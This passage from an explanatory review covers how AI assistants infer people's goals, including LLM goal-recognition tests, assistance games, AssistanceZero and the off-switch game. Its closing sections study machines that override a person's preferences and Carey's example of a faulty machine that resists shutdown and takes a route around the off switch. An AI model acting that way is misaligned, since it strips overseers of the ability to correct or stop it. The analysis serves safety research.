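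| 50% | 77% (2.7) | 45% (1.7) | 36% (2.0) | 69% (1.1) |
| 100% | 97% (1.3) | 79% (1.3) | 45% (1.8) | 99% (1.2) |

The top row overstates how well the language models did. Picking 4.6 goals at random from 14.5 would include the true one about a third of the time, so GPT-5.4's 47% is a modest result. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, found the true goal more often than the landmark method at that stage, but only by naming nearly four times as many goals. On precision, which gives partial credit for ties, it scored 28% and the landmark method 39%. When every action was visible, it led 94% to 89%.

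GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o both got worse at first as they saw more actions, then improved. With 30% of the actions, GPT-5.4 found the true goal only 37% of the time, because it had narrowed its answer to two goals on average and often dropped the right one. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, never scored above 25% overall and often returned nothing.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge about which goals are likely and fails to update on new evidence. That may be part of the explanation, but general knowledge gives little reason to expect one tower of blocks over another. The scores would also stay flat if GPT-4o lost track of where the blocks were. The researchers also found explanations from GPT-4o that contradicted its own scores, and they found that it tended to favour whichever goal was listed first.

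GPT-OSS-20B also generated far more text than GPT-5.4, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem compared with about 1,200. The required answer format put the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason before answering couldn't use the explanation to work out its scores. This could explain why a small model beat a much larger one. The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing, and some models treated the gaps as errors in the record.

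Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Every problem came with a list of candidate goals, so the test doesn't show whether a language model can supply them.

### Learning what one traveller likes

Language models have had similar trouble inferring preferences from choices, which is closer to inverse reinforcement learning. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested them as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then found out which one the simulated traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible travellers had a different set of preferences.

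A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly got 58% of its recommendations right after one round and 81% after five. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round, and Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Giving the models 30 rounds instead of five didn't help much.

The researchers then trained Gemma on examples of a good assistant at work. Gemma reached 61% accuracy after five rounds when the examples always contained the traveller's true choice, and 76% when they contained the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong. Nobody could know the traveller's choice in the first round, so examples that are always right teach the model to be confident without evidence. The Bayesian program's guesses depend only on the evidence available so far, so a model can learn the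 rule behind them. The skill carried over to hotels and to shopping for real products.

In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what this training changes inside the model. The version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The researchers could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. Copying its estimates into the other version improved that version's recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained one. The version trained on true choices therefore had less accurate estimates and also made worse use of them.

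The models were fairly small, and the simulated travellers always chose by the same formula. Still, the results show that a language model can learn to update its beliefs properly, but that its general knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Dividing the work

If language models know what people usually want but may handle evidence badly, it makes sense to combine them with a method that handles it well. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for this division of work. Understanding someone in a maze takes both a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and the knowledge that people can't walk through walls. The researchers argue that only the first belongs to a theory of mind, and they represent it as a small programming language with words such as "knows" and "wants", which draws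 on outside knowledge as needed.

A hybrid recogniser can use a language model to propose goals, to estimate their prior probabilities, or to estimate the likelihood of some evidence. Ying and colleagues' maze program used GPT-3 to estimate the likelihood of an instruction, but its candidate goals were still a fixed list of four gems.

### GOOD: goals from a conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does not use a fixed list of candidate goals. It extends assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal only the person knows. In the extended version, the *open-universe assistance game*, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the interaction. For example, someone who begins with "buy cake ingredients" may later want "a vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy". The reward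 is the number of current goals that the situation satisfies.

Exact inference over every goal that someone could put into words is impossible, so they built an approximation called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some the person hasn't stated, and removes those that no longer seem likely. It then ranks the rest. In the more elaborate version, the model compares two sets at a time and decides which is likelier, as in a tournament. A win adds two points to a set's wins, and a defeat adds two to its losses. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The score is

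score = wins / (wins + losses)

A set that wins three comparisons and loses one has 6 points against 2, for a score of 75%. The system acts on sets with high scores and low variance, and may ask about the others.

Ma and colleagues call this probabilistic inference, but it doesn't apply Bayes' rule. The variance shrinks as the language model makes more comparisons, so the system can become more certain without learning anything new from the person. If the model makes the same misjudgement ten times, the system counts this as ten pieces of evidence. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method finds the best answer.

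A separate test of the ranking step shows how much its accuracy depends on the candidates. The test used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the answers standing in for goals. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, the tournament always chose it, while asking a model for the most likely candidate or for a set of probabilities worked 56 to 63% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, the tournament lost its advantage, scoring 33% against 27 to 37% for the other methods. The test was small, and its questions weren't about anyone's goals.

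Ma and colleagues tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. They compared it with two language-model baselines that didn't track goals, one using the full conversation and the other a summary. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both baselines, at a modestly higher cost per round. The gains were larger for the robot and coding than for shopping, where many different baskets would be acceptable.

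The "at least one version" standard favours GOOD, because it had several chances to win. Language models also played the users and did most of the judging. In a small check, human judges largely agreed with the models, with correlations of 0.99 for shopping baskets and 0.85 for the robot's actions. GOOD scored far higher on interpretability, but the researchers acknowledge that this was inevitable, because the measure penalised systems that didn't display goals.

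### Programs that explain a demonstration

In GOOD, a language model both proposes the goals and evaluates them. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a robot planner evaluates them instead. The observer sees one to three demonstrations of a task and must infer a short Python program that describes the demonstrator's goal. One such program means "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". The program records no movements. In a new kitchen, it identifies the utensils present and gives the planner a new task.

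The inference has four stages:

1. The system turns the camera images into a list of objects with their shapes and positions.
2. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, proposes several programs.
3. The planner works out how someone with each intention might have acted, including alternatives that the demonstrator didn't choose, and scores the demonstration against them.
4. The vision-language model sees the scores and the reasons for them, and proposes better programs. The cycle then repeats.

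The score applies Boltzmann rationality twice, once to the choice of strategy and once to how the demonstrator carried it out. A strategy counts as better if there are many efficient ways to carry it out, not just one. The alternatives matter because a detour suggests a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available.

The score also rewards specific programs. Suppose somebody moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" explain this. If only one in ten of the easy ways to move the mug keeps it upright, the demonstration is ten times as likely under the second program. Three such demonstrations together are a thousand times as likely under it.

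The researchers compared the system with the same vision-language model working without the planner's scores. On a set of simple two-dimensional tasks, they measured how often the inferred program led to the right behaviour in a new scene:

| Tasks | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| With counting or conditions, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

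The extra demonstrations helped much more when the planner scored the programs. Without the planner's scores, the language model gained little from seeing the task again, much like the flight-booking assistants that stopped improving after one round. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

On a real robot arm, the system recovered the right intention for three of four tidying and sorting tasks, while the versions without the planner's scores recovered none. The planned behaviour was right in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. The reported lead over the language-model baselines was 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The robot also dropped things, which these figures don't count.

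Four tasks is very few, and the demonstrators were deliberately teaching, whereas people going about their day don't try to make their intentions clear. The method also requires a planner that can simulate the activity, and the one used here could only pick up, move and place objects.

### When the usual guess is wrong

A language model's knowledge of what people usually want is valuable because most people are typical in most respects. Suppose 99 in 100 travellers care mainly about price and one cares mainly about speed. Those who care about speed choose a fast, expensive flight 80% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time, perhaps because an employer is paying. An observer that assumed both types were equally common would, after seeing a traveller choose the fast flight once, be 80% sure that the traveller cares mainly about speed. But of 1,000 travellers, 198 who care about price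 would choose the fast flight, along with only 8 who care about speed, so the correct probability is about 4%.

The observer may be right about nearly everyone, but its errors fall on the same few people, those with unusual preferences. The traveller who does care about speed has to choose the fast flight four times in a row before the observer rates speed as the more likely explanation. If the language model exaggerates how common the usual preference is and puts it at 9,999 in 10,000, the traveller has to choose the fast flight seven times in a row.

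Enough evidence will overcome a strong prior if the observer updates correctly. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the flight-booking research, describes language models that assume everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that does this and stops learning after one round may never discover what an unusual traveller wants. The researchers' training treated all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, including a preference for long, expensive flights. This is fair to unusual travellers, but it discards the knowledge of ordinary travellers that made a language model attractive.

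A compromise would be to keep the language model's prior but flatten it. The word-guessing experiment gives some support for this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues matched people's guesses poorly when they used raw word frequencies as the prior, and better when they made rare words less improbable. The players evidently expected rare words to come up more often than they do in ordinary text.

Flattening the prior doesn't help with goals that the language model never proposes. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, an unusual intention can rank almost as high as a common one once it is among the proposed programs, because the planner scores how well it explains the behaviour, regardless of how common it is. GOOD has no such check outside the language model, so the model may omit a goal it rates as implausible, or rank it low if it does propose it.

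A language model shown the hot-water bottle would probably propose filling it. It is less likely to propose a reason specific to one household, such as boiling the kettle every night because the sound settles the dog. In that case, the observer's candidate goals would again all be drinks, and the observer would need a "something else" hypothesis or a check of overall fit to notice that the person never takes out a cup.

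## What does an observer gain by helping or asking instead of only watching?

The observer in the kitchen could find out about the dog by asking why the kettle is on. It could also put out a cup and see whether the person uses it. Most of the observers described so far only watched someone who took no notice of them, and such a person has no reason to choose an action that would show which of two goals they have.

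### A limit on what watching can reveal

*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton thesis, proves that this limits how much a robot can infer, however rational the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains the proof with a small building task. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

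It is the person's turn. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block and, if they ignore the robot, will start with the side one half the time. If b is the robot's prior for the wide shape, seeing a block at the side changes it to

b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 25% for the wide shape therefore rises only to 40%. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put one at the side. Both sequences produce the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one can't get it. This happens whenever the prior for the wide shape is below one third.

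The formula already assumes a person who never makes a mistake, so a more rational person wouldn't help. In the general version, the robot can't become certain of a goal from an action that is also among the best for another goal it considers possible.

The ceiling applies to a single action. After three independent choices like this one, the 25% would have risen to 73%. But the robot has to place its block after seeing only one choice, and helpers often have to act on similarly little evidence.

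To get past the ceiling, the person has to choose with the robot in mind. Suppose the person wants the tall shape and expects a robot that reasons as above, with a prior of 25% and Boltzmann mistakes at β = 1. If the person starts at the side, the robot will correctly put its block on top 60% of the time. If the person starts on top, the robot can rule out the wide shape and will correctly put its block at the side 88% of the time, so the person should start on top. Someone who wants the wide shape should still start at the side. A robot that knows people reason like this can therefore take a block at the side as a sure sign of the wide shape, whatever its prior was.

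Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the person's behaviour *pedagogic* and the robot's reading of it *pragmatic*. They prove that the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal all along, provided that no two goals share a best signal and that signalling doesn't hurt performance on the task. The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, which is a demanding assumption. If the person imagines a more reliable robot, with β = 10, starting at the side works 98% of the time and starting on top nearly 100%, a difference many people wouldn't notice. The tests were simulations of the same block task, so they don't show whether people would come up with this code.

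### A detour that gives the goal away

Signalling a goal can also be worthwhile when it takes extra effort. Suppose someone is on their way to work in either the garden or the workshop, and a robot can fetch the watering can or the toolbox but not both at once. Fetching either one takes 8 steps. The usual way to both places is along a hall for 8 steps, then left or right for 2 more. A side passage leads only to the garden and takes 12 steps.

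A person who ignores the robot always takes the hall, so the robot can't tell where they are going until the ninth step. If it waits until then, it has the right tools by step 17. If it guesses at the start, it is wrong half the time, and the person then still waits until at least step 17.

Now suppose that the person uses the side passage whenever they want the garden. The first step reveals the goal, and the robot has the watering can ready before they arrive. The workshop needs no detour, because someone who enters the hall has passed up the garden signal. This is when the person can start work, assuming both goals are equally likely:

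| | Workshop | Garden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits until it is sure | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Robot guesses at the start | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Person signals with the passage | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Robot asks, which takes one step | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The signal works only if the robot expects one. A Boltzmann observer learns nothing from the first step into the passage, because that step wastes 2 steps whether the person is going to the garden or to the workshop. Someone going to the workshop would have to step back out.

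### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this kind of situation into a general model, the assistance game, which GOOD later extended to goals that come up in conversation. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and each sees the state and what the other does. Both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions. It is meant to help the person get what they want without coming to want the same things for itself. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee.

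Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither has to be added as a separate aim. The paper proves that behaving optimally in isolation is not, in general, the best way to teach. In its example, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

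Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples, but not by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on their own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each to teach the robot is the better choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

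In a simulated navigation task, a person who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person trying to teach the robot visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstration.

Solving such a game is hard because the robot has to plan for how its beliefs will change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process in which only the person's reward is hidden. This problem is much smaller but still difficult. The solution also assumes that the two sides agreed on their policies in advance, which the researchers accept is infeasible with real people.

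Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one, who favours better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and who takes the robot's beliefs into account. In one simulated kitchen, the person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects the person to signal their goal infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A robot using ordinary IRL doesn't make this inference. With four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. At β = 1, which makes the person's choices much more erratic, the rates were 29% and 24%.

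More than one code can work. If a person presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, the blue button could just as consistently mean the red object, as long as both sides use the same code. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious code, where blue means blue, but their simulations didn't test this.

### People may not teach as expected

Researchers disagree about whether robots should expect people to teach them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. It sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to use either, so the chance that grass is allowed falls only from 50% to 33%. A robot that expects teaching concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher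 would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person wasn't trying to teach, this robot may well be wrong even though it is certain.

In any game where a person and a robot share a reward, a robot that wrongly expects to be taught provably never does better than one that wrongly takes a teacher's actions at face value. A robot that takes actions at face value is by definition the best partner for a person who ignores it, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person. If the person then starts to teach the face-value robot, the result improves or stays the same.

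The teaching model did less well with real people than in theory. Sixty people walked through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half of them knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Even with this group, the robot that expected teaching inferred the dangerous colours slightly less accurately than the robot that took behaviour at face value, though the difference wasn't significant. Only 70% of the group fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot that expected teaching still did better when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, so real people evidently departed from the model in other ways too.

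Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals responds more strongly to whatever the person does, so people can steer it even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who has used the robot for a week and learned how it reacts. But it is little help to a visitor who wants the garden and takes the hall out of habit, because the robot will be certain that they want the workshop and so won't ask.

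### Helping while still guessing

An assistant often has to start helping before it is sure of the goal. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, built one for a grid of rooms with locked doors and coloured keys. It keeps a probability for each candidate goal. For each job it could do, such as fetching a key or opening a door, it calculates the number of steps this would save the actor under each goal:

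expected saving = Σ P(goal) × steps saved if that is the goal

It then starts the job with the highest expected saving and recalculates after every step. In one example, it opens a door early enough to shorten the actor's route from 17 steps to 11.

Helping also changes the behaviour that the observer is trying to interpret. An actor walking towards the blue key probably wants something behind the blue door. Once the helper has opened that door, the actor no longer needs the key and may take a route that would have made no sense before. The program therefore restarts goal recognition whenever a door or key changes, using its latest probabilities as the new prior.

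The researchers compared it with helpers that commit to one goal and never reconsider, and with one that treats all goals as equally likely throughout. The table gives the average number of steps that the simulated actor needed, including when some of its moves were random:

| Helper | No random moves | 20% random | 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 75.3 | 112.5 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely | 44.4 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
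| Commits after six actions | 44.6 | 59.6 | 84.3 |
| Commits once one goal leads slightly | 42.5 | 59.6 | 64.1 |
| Keeps updating | 40.8 | 50.6 | 65.4 |

A helper that committed to a goal after six actions did no better than one that didn't recognise goals at all, and did much worse when the actor was erratic. Most of the benefit came from opening doors that were useful under several goals, and recognising the actor's goal added less. At 40% noise, the threshold method was slightly ahead, although the paper describes its own method as the best at every noise level. Without random moves, the updating helper saved the actor at least one step in only 65% of cases.

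Shen and colleagues also point out that learning and helping can conflict, because staying close to a person makes it easier to predict what they will do, but the useful job may be somewhere else. Suppose that fetching the right key now would save 6 steps, and fetching it one step later would save 5. A helper that is 60% sure which key is right would save an average of 3.6 steps by leaving now. If one more step of watching would make it 95% sure, it would save an average of 4.75 by staying. The program doesn't make this comparison, because it considers only the immediate saving from each job. It didn't need to in the tests, because it could see the whole grid from anywhere and walk through walls.

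### Building a house together

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a task in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

An ordinary reinforcement learning program learned to do almost nothing, because at first most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero, which extends the chess and Go program AlphaZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

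The assistant learns by practising with a simulated person, so that person has to behave realistically. Laidlaw and colleagues tried models that pursue the reward as well as they can, models that imitate recordings of five people, and a combination in which a planner starts from the imitated behaviour. This is how much of a house a typical model of each kind built alone:

| | After 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
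|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward | 79% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 9% | 71% |
| Combination | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 95% |

Assistants trained with the reward-pursuing models did worst when paired with other simulated people. One of those models approximates Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in IRL, so that assumption was a poor basis for learning to help. Assistants trained with the combined model did best, building about a quarter of the house and reducing the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179.

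Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three assistants, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human player and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate such a player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls one block too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

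Sixteen people is a small group, but this is much better evidence than simulation alone. The task suited the method, however, because a blueprint fixed the goal and every block was either right or wrong, and few people know what they want from an assistant that exactly.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Nobody in the Minecraft study could ask questions. In the garden example, a question that takes one step does as well on average as the person's signal, and it doesn't rely on a shared code. Asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 3.5 steps, which is what the robot saves by knowing the goal from the start instead of guessing. If the robot is already 95% sure of the goal, knowing it would save only 0.35 steps, so the robot should fetch the watering can without asking. Shen and colleagues add that a robot can't keep questioning a worker who is trying to concentrate.

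Laidlaw and colleagues think assistance games could teach language models to ask more often. The usual training rewards a single reply, so a model gets little reward for a question that would help two messages later. They propose, but haven't tested, rewarding the model based on whether the whole conversation completes the user's task, with another language model playing the user during training.

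### When a machine has reason to accept correction

"Shall I go ahead?" is also a question, and the person can answer it by switching the machine off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot with three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0. Suppose that the action is worth 10 to the person if it is what they want and −20 if it isn't. The average results are:

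| Robot's confidence in the action | Acts at once | Proposes, person never errs | Proposes, person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 80% confidence, the robot does better by leaving the decision to the person, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Being switched off is evidence that the action was bad, and a robot that shares the person's goals has no reason to resist. The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99%, it still defers to a perfect judge but not to a fallible one, and at 100% it gains nothing by deferring to anyone.

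Sometimes a robot is right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot decides using its own estimate of the person's reliability, so it will override an unusual preference that it mistakes for an error.

Whether a machine defers to a person also depends on what each of them can see. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a machine using cooperative IRL shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person observes and that the person never requests a shutdown without need, neither of which is easy to guarantee in a kitchen.

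The argument assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The machine is uncertain which value applies. But in one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the −50 appears to the machine as +54. The risky action then looks better whatever the person wants. An instruction to shut down can't change that, because it only provides evidence about the person's wishes, and the machine has no doubt about the faulty formula.

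An off switch that works regardless of the machine's calculations fixes this example, because the person can order the safe action and switch the machine off if it disobeys. Carey shows that the fix fails if the machine has another route to its goal that avoids the state where the switch works. The faulty machine then takes that route, since its formula gives being switched off a lower value than carrying on.
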